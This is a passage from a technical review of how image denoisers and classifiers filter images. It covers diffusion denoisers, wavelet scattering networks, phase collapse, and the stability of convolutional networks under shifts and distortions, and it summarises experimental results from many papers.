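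Architecture clearly affects whether the wave patterns appear. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found them in a standard U-Net but not in a transformer, and *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports the same difference. The transformer had a smaller gap between training and test performance than the U-Net when trained on 1,000 or 10,000 images, so a denoiser can generalise well without a basis of these patterns.

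### Denoisers trained on separate images

Diffusion models use a denoiser to generate images. They start from pure noise and apply the denoiser repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a picture remains. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used this process to test how much a denoiser depends on its particular training images. They trained two denoisers on sets of faces with no images in common and started both from the same noise.

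When trained on up to 100 images each, the networks reproduced images from their own training sets. With 100,000 each, they generated nearly identical faces that were in neither set, although from one starting point the two networks generated different faces. The test compares what the networks compute, so their individual weights may still differ, as they do between classifiers trained in separate runs.

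Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, offer a simpler explanation for much of the agreement. If the training images have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear denoiser is

$$D(y)=\mu+\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y-\mu).$$

A linear denoiser computed from the mean and covariance of the training images applies the same filter to every image at a given noise level. Two large random samples of faces have almost the same mean and covariance, so they give almost the same linear denoiser, and the faces it generates resemble those from U-Nets and transformers. When Wang and colleagues split the images into groups with different means or variances, the networks trained on them agreed much less. Across individual images, however, closeness to the linear denoiser's result only weakly predicted how well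 the networks agreed, with a correlation of 0.24.

A fixed linear filter is a good substitute for a trained denoiser only at some noise levels. In *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, Li, Dai and Qu studied noise levels from 0.002 to 80 and found that a linear denoiser closely matches a trained one above 20 and below 0.1. The match below 0.1 means little, because a denoiser with almost no noise to remove just returns its input. Between these levels, where most of the recognisable content forms, the trained networks were clearly nonlinear. In *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, Wang and Vastola (2025) replaced the first 20–30% of the generation steps with a linear formula without reducing quality. Image-dependent filters therefore matter most at intermediate noise levels.

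### Why one filter at a time is not enough

The weights of $u_2$ in the three-unit network, ¼ and −¾, are the same whether the image is (5, 3) or (9, 1), but they affect the output only for (9, 1). A real denoiser has many more rectifiers. The version of DnCNN that Kadkhodaie and colleagues used has 19 rectified layers of 64 channels, or about 1.9 million rectifiers for an image of 40×40 pixels. The contribution of a single 3×3 filter depends on which of the rectifiers after it are active.

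A network's overall filter can change from one image to the next even when some of its filters are fixed. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) places a fixed bank of Gabor filters in front of a denoiser built from ConvNeXt blocks, but the nonlinear layers after the bank can still make the overall filter depend on the image.

The Jacobian has the opposite weakness, because it describes the network only near one input. Someone who calculated only $A(5,3)$ would not discover that $u_2$ exists. Similarly, the Jacobian for a photograph without a watermark need not show how the network responds to one. Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local", since a small change in the image can switch units on or off. The output changes only slightly at such a switch. For example, the input (9, 2.9) gives about (6.03, 5.88) and (9, 3.1) gives (6.05, 6.05), although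 the Jacobians at these two inputs are quite different.

Even so, a network's Jacobian can reveal properties that its error does not. In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) compared three pre-trained models with indistinguishable denoising errors. The models that generated better images had larger Jacobian eigenvalues, and training that increased the leading eigenvalues improved the images. *JaRS* (2026) uses sums over the rows of the Jacobian to locate image regions that a diffusion model has memorised.

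### From denoisers to classifiers

A classifier with rectifiers also applies a different linear map to each image, but its Jacobian has one row per class rather than one per pixel. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels and a thousand classes, the Jacobian is a 1,000 × 150,528 matrix. Because this matrix is not square, it has singular vectors but no eigenvectors, and the theorem that relates a denoiser's Jacobian to a covariance does not apply. Classification also doesn't require preserving contours that don't help tell the classes apart. All the evidence for contour-following bases comes from denoisers.

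The biases are also a practical obstacle. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) trained image classifiers without them and lost little accuracy, and *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) found that such classifiers train almost like ordinary ones. In a bias-free classifier, multiplying each pixel by its entry in the matrix row for a class gives contributions that add up exactly to that class's score.

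*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) reports that most modern classifiers lose their accuracy if their biases are deleted after training. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the sum of the contributions was far from the actual score, and matched it only after the network was retrained without biases. An auditor who wants the exact decomposition would therefore have to retrain the classifier, and would then be inspecting a different network from the one in use.

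## What is lost when filters are fixed in advance or held close to wavelets?

A network with fixed wavelets can classify ImageNet photographs about as accurately as a small ResNet if it learns how to combine its channels. If only the final classifier is learned, most of that accuracy is lost. Learning the wavelets themselves can also improve accuracy, but a penalty that keeps them close to their original shapes reduces the gain.

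### Learning only the classifier

In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) trained a linear classifier on the outputs of a scattering transform. The classifier computes a weighted sum of these outputs for each category and picks the category with the highest sum. It classified 17.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A similar network with random filters instead of wavelets reached 12.9%, only 4.5 percentage points lower.

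The scattering outputs still contained most of the image. Oyallon and colleagues checked this by reconstructing photographs from them, much as Mallat's 2016 review did. With averaging windows of up to 16 pixels, the reconstructions looked like the originals. At 32 and 64 pixels, several corners and borders were wrong, although the scattering outputs of the reconstructions almost exactly matched those of the originals. At 128 pixels and above, only some textures survived. The classifier that scored 17.4% used a 16-pixel window, so a weighted sum of its features rarely identified what a picture showed even though the picture could be reconstructed from them.

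### Learning the layers above the wavelets

With a 16-pixel window and eight orientations, the transform turns a 224×224 photograph into a 14×14 grid with 1,251 numbers at each position. Oyallon and colleagues added three learned 1×1 layers, which process each position separately, and then three fully connected layers, which combine the positions. This network classified 57.0% of the photographs correctly, compared with 56.9% for AlexNet. Before the fully connected layers, each unit depends on only one 16×16 patch, whereas units in AlexNet's second layer cover about 32 pixels. Apparently, a network can match AlexNet's accuracy without learning its early filters, and without combining distant parts of the image until near the end.

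AlexNet was an old standard by then, so to get closer to newer networks, Oyallon and colleagues put a ten-layer ResNet on top of a scattering transform with an 8-pixel window. The combined network's accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 with a similar number of weights. Its top-5 error, the share of photographs whose category is not among the network's five best guesses, was 11.4%, compared with about 11% for ResNet-18. But the ResNet layers learn their own 3×3 spatial filters, so this result shows only that the first few layers don't need to be learned.

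On CIFAR-10 there was a real loss. The hybrid of scattering and learned layers reached 93.1%, while a network of the same family that learned everything reached 95.7%. Oyallon and colleagues point out that other researchers had carefully tuned the training settings for networks that learn from pixels, and that they used these settings largely unchanged. With fewer training images the order reversed:

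| CIFAR-10 training images | Scattering and learned layers | All layers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| 500 | 54.7% | 46.5% |
| 1,000 | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| 50,000 | 93.1% | 95.7% |

In the reverse experiment, Oyallon and colleagues trained a hybrid network on CIFAR-10, froze its upper layers and replaced the scattering transform with five ordinary convolutional layers. After the new layers were trained, the network's accuracy was within about one percentage point of the hybrid's 91.4%. They take this as a sign that a network can learn the scattering representation. However, they trained the new layers to classify images, not to reproduce the scattering outputs, so the layers may have learned some other representation that the frozen layers could use about as well.

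### Learning only how channels combine

Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, used fixed wavelets for every spatial filter, including those in the upper layers, and trained only the 1×1 weights and the classifier. Their network still reaches the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Their explanation starts from the premise that a linear classifier needs classes to have different average features and little variation around each average. Suppose a wavelet's output has a standard deviation of 1 for one class and 3 for another, but averages zero for both, so the averages don't distinguish the classes. If the outputs are Gaussian, a rectifier changes the averages to 0.40 and 1.20 by setting negative values to zero. Fixed wavelets followed by rectifiers can therefore separate the class averages without learning.

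To reduce the variation that remains within each class, the network applies soft-thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount $\lambda$ and sets values of magnitude below $\lambda$ to zero. Suppose a class has an average of 5 in one channel and 0 in the others, with noise of standard deviation 1 in all of them. With $\lambda=1.5$, the variance in the other channels falls from 1 to about 0.05, while the average of 5 drops only to about 3.5. This works if each class has large values in only a few channels, and the learned 1×1 weights combine the channels to produce this pattern. Zarka and colleagues prove that thresholding has this effect for mixtures of Gaussians whose centres are sparse in this way, but they do not prove that classes of photographs have this form.

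Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, then found that the thresholding was unnecessary. Each layer of their network computes

$$x_{j+1}=|W P_j x_j|,$$

where $P_j$ contains the learned channel weights, $W$ filters each of the resulting channels with fixed Morlet wavelets and a low-pass filter, and the bars stand for the complex modulus. They also tried a version with a skip connection, which passes $WP_jx_j$ to the next layer alongside its modulus.

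| Network | CIFAR-10 error | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering, linear classifier | 27.7% | 73.0% |
| With learned channel weights | 11.7% | 35.9% |
| With learned channel weights and skip connection | 7.7% | 30.1% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) or ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 8.8% | 30.2% |

The plain scattering transform classifies 27% of ImageNet photographs correctly here, compared with 17.4% in the 2018 experiment, but this version is deeper. Learning the channel weights halves its ImageNet error. Adding the skip connection closes the rest of the gap to ResNet-18, and either of two effects could explain this gain. The connection preserves information that the modulus discards, and it also lets several wavelets act in a row with no modulus between them, which produces larger filters tuned to narrower frequency bands.

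### Modulus or threshold?

A complex wavelet output has a size and a phase, and shifting the image mostly changes the phase. If $x_\tau$ is the image $x$ shifted by $\tau$, and the wavelet has frequency $\xi$ and bandwidth $\sigma$, Guth and colleagues prove that at every position

$$\big|x_\tau\star\psi-e^{-i\xi\cdot\tau}(x\star\psi)\big|\;\le\;\sigma\,|\tau|\,\|x\|.$$

For a wavelet with a wavelength of 8 pixels, a shift of 2 pixels changes the phase by 90°, and a shift of 4 pixels reverses the sign of the output.

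Suppose two classes of striped images have stripe strengths of 1 and 3, and the stripes can start anywhere. The outputs for the first class lie on a circle of radius 1 around zero in the complex plane, and those for the second on a circle of radius 3. Both averages are zero and no straight line separates the circles. The modulus turns all outputs of the first class into 1 and all those of the second into 3. Soft-thresholding with $\lambda=0.5$ shrinks the radii to 0.5 and 2.5, but the circles stay centered on zero, so both averages are still zero.

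Guth and colleagues use "phase collapse" to mean that the modulus discards the phase, and with it the variation that comes from small shifts. To test whether this matters in practice, they replaced the modulus in their network with soft-thresholding, using learned thresholds. Accuracy fell considerably, as it did with other functions that change the size of an output but keep its phase.

Guth and Zarka (2022) report in a conference poster on this work that the comparison also held in an ordinary ResNet. Replacing its rectifiers with soft-thresholding considerably reduced accuracy, but replacing them with absolute values did not. Rectifiers can also approximate the modulus, as they do in some edge units in InceptionV1.

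From these results, Guth and colleagues conclude that phase collapse is sufficient and necessary for high accuracy. The claim of sufficiency needs some care because a network that collapses every phase has an ImageNet error 5.7 points above ResNet-18's, and the version that closes this gap can also pass phases on. They explain that the phase records where something is in the image, and at large scales this can help identify it. For example, the sky tends to be at the top of photographs.

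The phase matters more in tasks that need a value for every pixel. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) reports that keeping the phase improved a network for such tasks by 1.03 decibels. If these decibels measure squared error, as they usually do, the error fell by about a fifth. Forcing the phase to vary smoothly across the image made the results worse, because sharp changes of phase at an edge encode the edge's direction and which side is brighter.

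### Would other fixed filters do as well?

Other fixed filters can also reach high accuracy, so the success of fixed wavelets does not show that wavelets are special. Frozen random filters did well in Gavrikov and Keuper's CIFAR-10 networks, as long as a 1×1 convolution could recombine them. On ImageNet the choice of filter mattered more. Filters that Trockman and colleagues drew from their covariance formula gave nearly the same accuracy as learned ones, while independent random weights did much worse. The filters from the formula are smooth and concentrated near the centre, but they are not wavelets.

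A fair test would replace the wavelets in the network from *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* with other fixed filters of the same size, such as smooth random ones, and leave everything else unchanged. The comparison between 17.4% and 12.9% is less informative because only a linear classifier was trained in each case. Learned channel weights might make up for much of the difference between the two sets of filters.

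The theory of phase collapse gives a reason to prefer wavelets. A shift becomes a simple change of phase only if a filter responds to a narrow range of frequencies and comes in a pair, with one copy a quarter of a wavelength behind the other. Independent random filters have neither property. How much this matters for accuracy once the channel weights are learned remains to be measured.

### Wavelets that can change

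*Parametric Scattering Networks* lets training adjust the wavelets, but only through four numbers per filter, whereas a 5×5 filter with complex values has 25 weights, each with a real and an imaginary part. Every filter therefore remains a Morlet wavelet throughout training. The set of filters can still lose its even coverage of scales and orientations, because training adjusts each filter separately.

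In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) give the network more freedom. They set the weights of an ordinary convolutional network so that it computes exactly the scattering transform, then train all the weights with a penalty for moving away from their initial values. They want the weights, and not just the architecture, to correspond to a known algorithm.

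The network has four to six blocks. Each block applies four Morlet wavelets and a low-pass filter, all on 5×5 grids, takes the modulus of the wavelet outputs and keeps every second value in each direction. Unlike a scattering transform, the network also has filters that connect each channel to a limited number of others. These connecting filters start at zero, so they have no effect until training changes them. Training can also change the wavelets.

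The first phase of training updates only the linear classifier. The second updates the whole network to minimise the training error plus a penalty $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|$, where $\theta$ contains the filter weights and $\theta_0$ their starting values.

### Does staying close to the start help?

Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound on the error for new images. Suppose the weights move a distance of at most $R$ from the start, and there are $M$ training images. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

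$$E_{\text{new}}\;\le\;E_{\text{train}}+4\sqrt{\frac{R^2\,h\ln(4dh)/\tau^2+\ln(6M/\delta)}{M-1}},$$

where $E_{\text{train}}$ is the share of training images that the network gets wrong or only narrowly right, $d$ is the number of weight matrices and $h$ is the largest side of any of them. The number $\tau$ is how much one can disturb each matrix without changing the network's outputs by more than a small set amount. If $\tau$ stays the same, doubling $R$ requires about four times as many images for the same guarantee.

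But in the paper's proof for the scattering transform, $\tau$ shrinks as $R$ grows, roughly in proportion to $(1+R)^{-(L-1)}$, where $L$ is the largest number of wavelets in a path. With $L=4$, going from $R=1$ to $R=2$ makes the main term nearly seven times as large, whereas it would only double if $\tau$ were constant. The proof also treats every path separately, while the trained network can combine channels.

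The bound is too loose to predict actual errors. With 3,008 training images, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, six matrices with a side of 100, $\tau$ equal to $R$ and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is about 2, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. They say they use the bound only to guide the design of the training.

They tested the networks on four collections of images. DTD contains textures sorted by descriptive words, EuroSAT satellite images of land, MINC-2500 materials in everyday photographs, and SuroTex surface textures. For comparison they trained the same architecture from random weights, as well as a network of the type Zarka and colleagues designed. With all the training data, the average accuracies were:

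| Network | DTD | EuroSAT | MINC-2500 | SuroTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering | 35.4% | 87.1% | 40.6% | 94.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 43.3% | 94.5% | 57.2% | 98.9% |
| Fine-tuned, $\lambda=0.1$ | 42.3% | 93.2% | 53.3% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuned, $\lambda=1$ | 40.8% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 97.6% |
| Random start, no penalty | 34.1% | 92.0% | 55.4% | 98.8% |
| Fixed wavelets, learned channel weights | 21.9% | 92.0% | 69.6% | 99.5% |

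Starting from wavelets helped on every collection, though on SuroTex the difference from a random start was smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty lowered accuracy on all four collections, by 1 to 7 points at $\lambda=1$. With less training data, the penalised networks were sometimes more accurate, but always by less than a point.

On MINC-2500, the penalty reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 20 points to 3, as the bound suggests it should. But the gap shrank because training accuracy fell from about 77% to 53%. Test accuracy fell too, so the smaller gap was not worth much. On EuroSAT, the gap grew slightly.

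Starting from wavelets helped most when there were few training images. With eight or nine images per class on EuroSAT, the network fine-tuned from wavelets reached 64.8%, compared with 45.4% for the one with a random start. With one image per class on SuroTex, they reached 60.1% and 49.0%. The fixed scattering transform did worse than both, with 27.8% on EuroSAT and 34.7% on SuroTex. This is surprising because in Bruna and Mallat's results on handwritten digits, fixed filters had their largest advantage with few images. However, Bruna and Mallat used a different classifier, and digits vary mainly by small shifts and distortions.

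The last row of the table is the hardest to explain. Fixed wavelets with learned channel weights won on MINC-2500 by 12 points but came last on DTD, which has only about 64 training images per class, compared with well over a thousand in MINC-2500. On DTD, this network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 21.9% of the test images, so it had mostly memorised the training set. It also had 26.8 million weights, ten times as many as the fine-tuned network. Its win on MINC-2500 shows that a network with fixed wavelets can beat one with trainable spatial filters. The win doesn't prove that learning channel weights is better than adjusting the wavelets, because the network also had 9.5 million weights and eight orientations, compared with 2.6 million and four for the fine-tuned network.

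### Recreating textures

Classification accuracy reveals little about how much of an image's appearance the features retain. As a second measure, Zhang and colleagues synthesised textures by matching the scattering averages of a reference image, as Mallat had done. The synthesised images had textures similar to the originals but arranged differently, so the averages must contain much of what makes a texture recognisable.

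To improve the scattering outputs for colour images, Zhang and colleagues also matched the correlations between red, green and blue, then adjusted the distribution of brightness in each colour to that of the reference. They judged the results by eye. They did not repeat the synthesis with features from a trained network, so it is unclear from the images whether learned features would capture more.

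### Are the trained filters still wavelets?

Zhang and colleagues checked the filters in three ways, first measuring how strongly each filter responds to a flat patch relative to its overall strength. A true wavelet would score zero. In the randomly initialized network, the median filter scored about as badly as the worst one, so large responses to flat patches were typical. In the fine-tuned network, the median score stayed close to zero, but the worst score moved further from zero as the training set grew. The penalty limited this drift.

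The randomly initialized network nearly matched the fine-tuned one on SuroTex and beat the fixed wavelets on EuroSAT and MINC-2500. Good accuracy evidently does not require filters with zero mean, and ordinary training does not reliably produce them. The nonzero means may be partly left over from the random starting weights, which don't sum to zero either. Zhang and colleagues note that the zero-mean test can rule out a filter as a wavelet but cannot confirm that it is one.

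They therefore also looked for the Morlet wavelet $m$ closest to each trained filter $f$ and computed

$$\rho=\min_m\frac{\|f-m\|}{\|f\|}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, the best Morlet wavelet leaves 9% of the filter's energy unexplained. Filters that had changed less had a smaller $\rho$. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared networks whose weights had changed by the same amount, and found that the fine-tuned filters were much closer to Morlet wavelets than those trained from a random start. They conclude that the smaller change does not fully explain the resemblance.

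That comparison favours the fine-tuned filters. A filter that starts as a Morlet wavelet and moves a distance of 0.3 ends at most 0.3 from the nearest Morlet wavelet, because it started as one. A random filter may start far from every Morlet wavelet, so it has no such limit. A better test would compare each fine-tuned filter's distance from the nearest wavelet with its distance from its own starting point. If it were much closer to the nearest wavelet, training would have turned one wavelet into another instead of distorting it.

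The third check compared each trained filter's fitted orientation, frequency and width with those of the most similar filter in the original bank. At $\lambda=1$ the changes were close to zero on all four collections. Without the penalty they were much larger on DTD, MINC-2500 and SuroTex. On these three, the most accurate fine-tuned network is therefore also the one whose filters moved furthest from the original bank. On EuroSAT the bank hardly changed at any setting, so the 7-point gain over fixed scattering must come from small adjustments to the filters or from the new connections between channels.

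### Do wavelets make the channel weights readable?

We know in advance what each channel of a scattering transform represents, unlike the channels of an ordinary network. For example, one might hold the response to fine detail at 45° in the red channel of the image. A learned layer directly above these channels should therefore be easier to interpret.

Oyallon and colleagues analysed the first 1×1 layer of their ImageNet network. For each unit, they computed the Fourier transform of the weights for the eight orientations at a given scale and colour, treating orientation as a circle. If all eight weights are equal, only frequency zero is present, and the unit's response doesn't depend on which way a pattern is turned. Weights that alternate between positive and negative have a high frequency. Most of the energy was at low frequencies, so the weights change gradually from one orientation to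 the next, and a small rotation of the pattern changes the unit's response only a little. They conclude that the layer builds invariance to local rotations.

This gives some support to Mallat's proposal about channels, but gradual change is a weaker property than the repeated weights he described. The gradual change could also have a simpler cause. Neighbouring orientations give strongly correlated outputs, and weight decay, which Oyallon and colleagues used, tends to spread weight evenly over correlated inputs.

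The layer was also fairly sparse in this form. Setting 80% of the Fourier coefficients to zero, without retraining, lowered accuracy by only two points. That still leaves about 250 coefficients for each of 1,024 units, which is far too many to read one by one. The next layer receives 1,024 learned mixtures, which are no longer labeled with a scale or an orientation.

In the phase-collapse network, each learned mixture passes through wavelets of known orientation before the next mixing step, so part of each channel's label, its orientation, is known again at every layer. We might then know that a weight applies to mixture 37 at 45° without knowing what mixture 37 represents. Guth and Zarka's poster lists the analysis of these weights as ongoing work. The later rainbow experiments described such weights by their covariance but did not determine what individual mixtures respond to.

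The network of Zhang and colleagues could be easier to interpret in one respect. Its connections between channels all start at zero, so any nonzero connection after training was learned, and the penalty keeps these connections small. But their tests examine the filters' shapes, not what the connections do. The tests also don't separate the accuracy gained by changing the wavelets from the accuracy gained by combining channels. Training a version with the connections frozen at zero would show how much of the improvement depends on them.

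## Are learned features as stable under shifts and distortions as wavelet features?

Trained networks have no stability guarantee like the scattering transform's, and shifting a photograph by one pixel can change how they classify it. They learn some stability from their training images, but mainly for photographs that resemble those images.

### How a one-pixel shift changes the output

If an image shifts by a pixel, the output of a convolution shifts by a pixel too, and the output's average over all positions stays the same except for border effects. This remains true after a rectifier but not after downsampling.

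Max pooling in pairs keeps the larger value of each pair, so it turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves one pixel to the left, wrapping around at the ends, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the same pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The average of the pooled values doubles from 0.5 to 1.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) explains this example by splitting max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum of each pixel and its right-hand neighbour at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This sequence still shifts with the image. The second step keeps every other value, so the result depends on where the pattern starts.

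The sequence has an average of 0.75 and a component that alternates between −0.25 and +0.25. Keeping every second value turns this component into a constant, either −0.25 or +0.25, so the average becomes 0.5 or 1. This is aliasing, in which a fine pattern appears as a coarser one after downsampling. Under the sampling theorem, aliasing cannot happen if downsampling keeps at least two values per cycle of the finest wave in the signal.

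In general, a network with downsampling gives exactly the same output only for shifts by a multiple of its total downsampling factor. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) puts this factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so only one in 3,600 possible two-dimensional shifts keeps the output exactly the same.

### How often predictions change

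Azulay and Weiss tested trained networks on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. In one test they cut a square out of each photograph, then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In another they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The table shows how often the network's top category changed. Keras and PyTorch are software packages that come with their own trained versions of these networks.

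| Network | Shifted crop | Small image on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 7% | 19% |

These rates are high for a change that people cannot see, especially since nobody searched for the most harmful shift. The rates for the two versions of ResNet50 differ by more than chance would explain, so they must depend on something besides the architecture, such as the training or how the software prepares images.

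Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to ignore a one-pixel shift only for images like those in the training set, even though they see many randomly placed crops during training. The training images of a class can be very similar. For example, nearly all the ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face. Azulay and Weiss used the features of a ResNet50 to measure how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest training images. Shifting the crop almost never changed the prediction for the images with the closest resemblance, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for those with the least.

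The network classifies unusual images with less confidence, so a tiny change can switch the top category. But the top category's probability also changed more on average for these images, so near-ties between categories don't account for the whole effect.

Removing downsampling makes a convolutional network stable under shifts. On CIFAR-10, a network without downsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as a similar network with downsampling, at around 80%. Processing large photographs without downsampling takes too much computation.

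### Blurring before downsampling

Zhang's remedy is to blur between the two steps of max pooling. With the weights ¼, ½, ¼, the sequence from the example becomes 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, repeating. Keeping every second value then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, depending on the starting position. The values still differ, but both averages are 0.75 because the blur has removed the alternating component. A scattering transform uses the same order, taking the modulus, then blurring, then downsampling.

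On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained without shifted images gave two random shifts of the same image the same category 88.1% of the time. Adding a blur seven pixels wide raised this to 98.1%. When training included shifted images, the blur raised agreement from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowered accuracy on shifted images from 93.8% to 93.2%.

On ImageNet, blurring made ResNet50 up to 2.1 percentage points more consistent and 0.7 to 0.9 points more accurate. Zhang had not expected the gain in accuracy, because blurring discards information.

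Azulay and Weiss retested the blurred ImageNet networks and found only a modest improvement. With small images on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps, which can create new fine detail after the blur. For example, blurring a single bright pixel with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 gives those same five values. Keeping every second value leaves 1, 6, 1 or, after a one-pixel shift, 4, 4. Both sets add up to 8, but if the next layer subtracts 5 from each value and applies a rectifier, the totals become 1 and 0.

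*Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) addresses both problems by using stronger learned blurs in deeper layers and a nonlinear activation function with a built-in low-pass filter.

Downsampling can also choose which values to keep based on the data. In the first example, a rule that keeps whichever half of the sequence has the larger sum would return 1, 1, 1, 1 both times. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses adaptive downsampling to achieve exact invariance without blurring. However, the tests used images that wrap around at the edges. When a camera moves, new content enters on one side, and no method of downsampling can correct for that.

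### When max pooling acts like a modulus

Max pooling can also make features more stable. Leterme and colleagues show that max pooling after a Gabor-like filter can approximate the complex modulus that the scattering transform uses.

The output of such a filter at one position is roughly $M\cos\theta$, where $M$ is the modulus and $\theta$ the phase. A small shift in position changes $\theta$ considerably but $M$ very little, so the maximum over a pooling window is close to $M$ if the window contains a position where $\theta$ is close to zero.

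Whether it does depends on the stripes. AlexNet's first layer computes an output every 4 pixels, and the pooling step takes the maximum of a 3×3 block of these outputs:

| Stripes that the filter responds to | Phases in the block | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical, repeating every 4 pixels | All the same | Between $-M$ and $M$ |
| Vertical, repeating every 12 pixels | Three, 120° apart | Between $0.5M$ and $M$ |
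| Slanted, repeating every 36 pixels across and 12 down | Nine, 40° apart | Between $0.94M$ and $M$ |

In the first row, pooling does nothing to remove the phase, and a shift of two pixels can turn $M$ into $-M$. In the last row, the result is almost the modulus.

Leterme and colleagues tested the theory on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a bank of fixed wavelets. A one-pixel horizontal shift barely changed the modulus at any frequency. Max pooling was much less stable at the frequencies where the theory predicts a poor match, except when the stripes ran parallel to the shift.

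The shift test was not repeated with trained filters. These fit the theory's assumptions only loosely, because part of their energy lies outside the frequency band the theory allows. The formal bound for max pooling also depends on an unproved conjecture. Even for the exact modulus, the bound allows a one-pixel shift to change the output by up to 39% at the bandwidth assumed for AlexNet, so the experimental results are much better than the theory guarantees.

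### Stability that networks learn

Distortions move different parts of an image by different amounts. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) placed a 5×5 grid of points on each ImageNet photograph, moved every point by up to 10 pixels in each direction and warped the image smoothly to match. They measured how much each layer's features changed, relative to the typical distance between the features of two unrelated photographs.

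Before training, networks with max pooling were more stable under distortions than those without it. After training, both kinds were about equally stable in every layer, so pooling is not necessary for stability. The networks with pooling became more sensitive to distortions during training, so they apparently started out too stable for the task.

Ruderman and colleagues attribute much of the learned stability to smoother filters. A smooth filter works like a rougher filter combined with a blur, so training can produce the effect of pooling without a pooling layer. They found that smoothing the random starting filters made untrained networks more stable. In artificial tasks where each class consisted of distorted copies of one digit, stronger distortions led to smoother filters. Filters also became smoother during training on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

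The task also affects stability. Networks with different kinds of downsampling developed similar patterns of stability when trained on true labels, but very different ones when trained on random labels.

### Relative stability

A network could be insensitive to distortions simply because it is insensitive to everything. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, therefore compare distortions with random noise of the same size. A diffeomorphism is a smooth distortion that can be undone smoothly. If $f(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$, $\tau x$ is the distorted image and $\eta$ is the noise, the relative stability is

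$$R_f=\frac{\big\langle\|f(\tau x)-f(x)\|^2\big\rangle_{x,\tau}}{\big\langle\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2\big\rangle_{x,\eta}}.$$

The angle brackets stand for a mean or a median over many images and random draws. The noise has the same length as the average change in pixel values that the distortions cause. A value of 1 means the network reacts equally to distortions and noise, and a small value means it reacts much less to distortions.

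Petrini and colleagues used random distortions that move pixels near the centre by about one pixel. Before training, $R_f$ was close to 1. After training, it was mostly between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNets and EfficientNets across four image datasets. For LeNet, an early convolutional network, it fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets tested.

Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, test error was about $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, so an $R_f$ of 0.01 corresponds to an error of 2% and an $R_f$ of 0.1 to about 6%. The correlation between the logarithms of test error and $R_f$ was 0.97. Sensitivity to distortions alone predicted error much less well.

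Training can lower $R_f$ even while making a network more sensitive to distortions. Suppose it raises the response to distortions from 0.01 to 0.02 and the response to noise from 0.01 to 0.4. Then $R_f$ falls from 1 to 0.05. Petrini and colleagues found that training on more images always made networks more sensitive to noise, while sensitivity to distortions rose in some cases and fell in others. They suggest that a good classifier has to change its output steeply near the boundary between two classes, which makes it more sensitive to noise.

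All 15 architectures learn their filters, so the results don't include $R_f$ for a scattering transform. Measuring it on the same images would allow a direct comparison between learned and wavelet features.

### Averages and guarantees

Ruderman and Petrini each measured the effect of randomly chosen distortions. Their results are hard to compare with Mallat's theorem, which limits the effect of every distortion that meets its conditions, on every image. Petrini and colleagues use medians for their main results, and a median would stay the same even if the largest 40% of the effects were far larger. Their conclusions also held for means, but a mean can hide a few extreme cases. Ruderman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only average sensitivity, and cite earlier studies in which networks were quite sensitive to distortions chosen to do the most harm.

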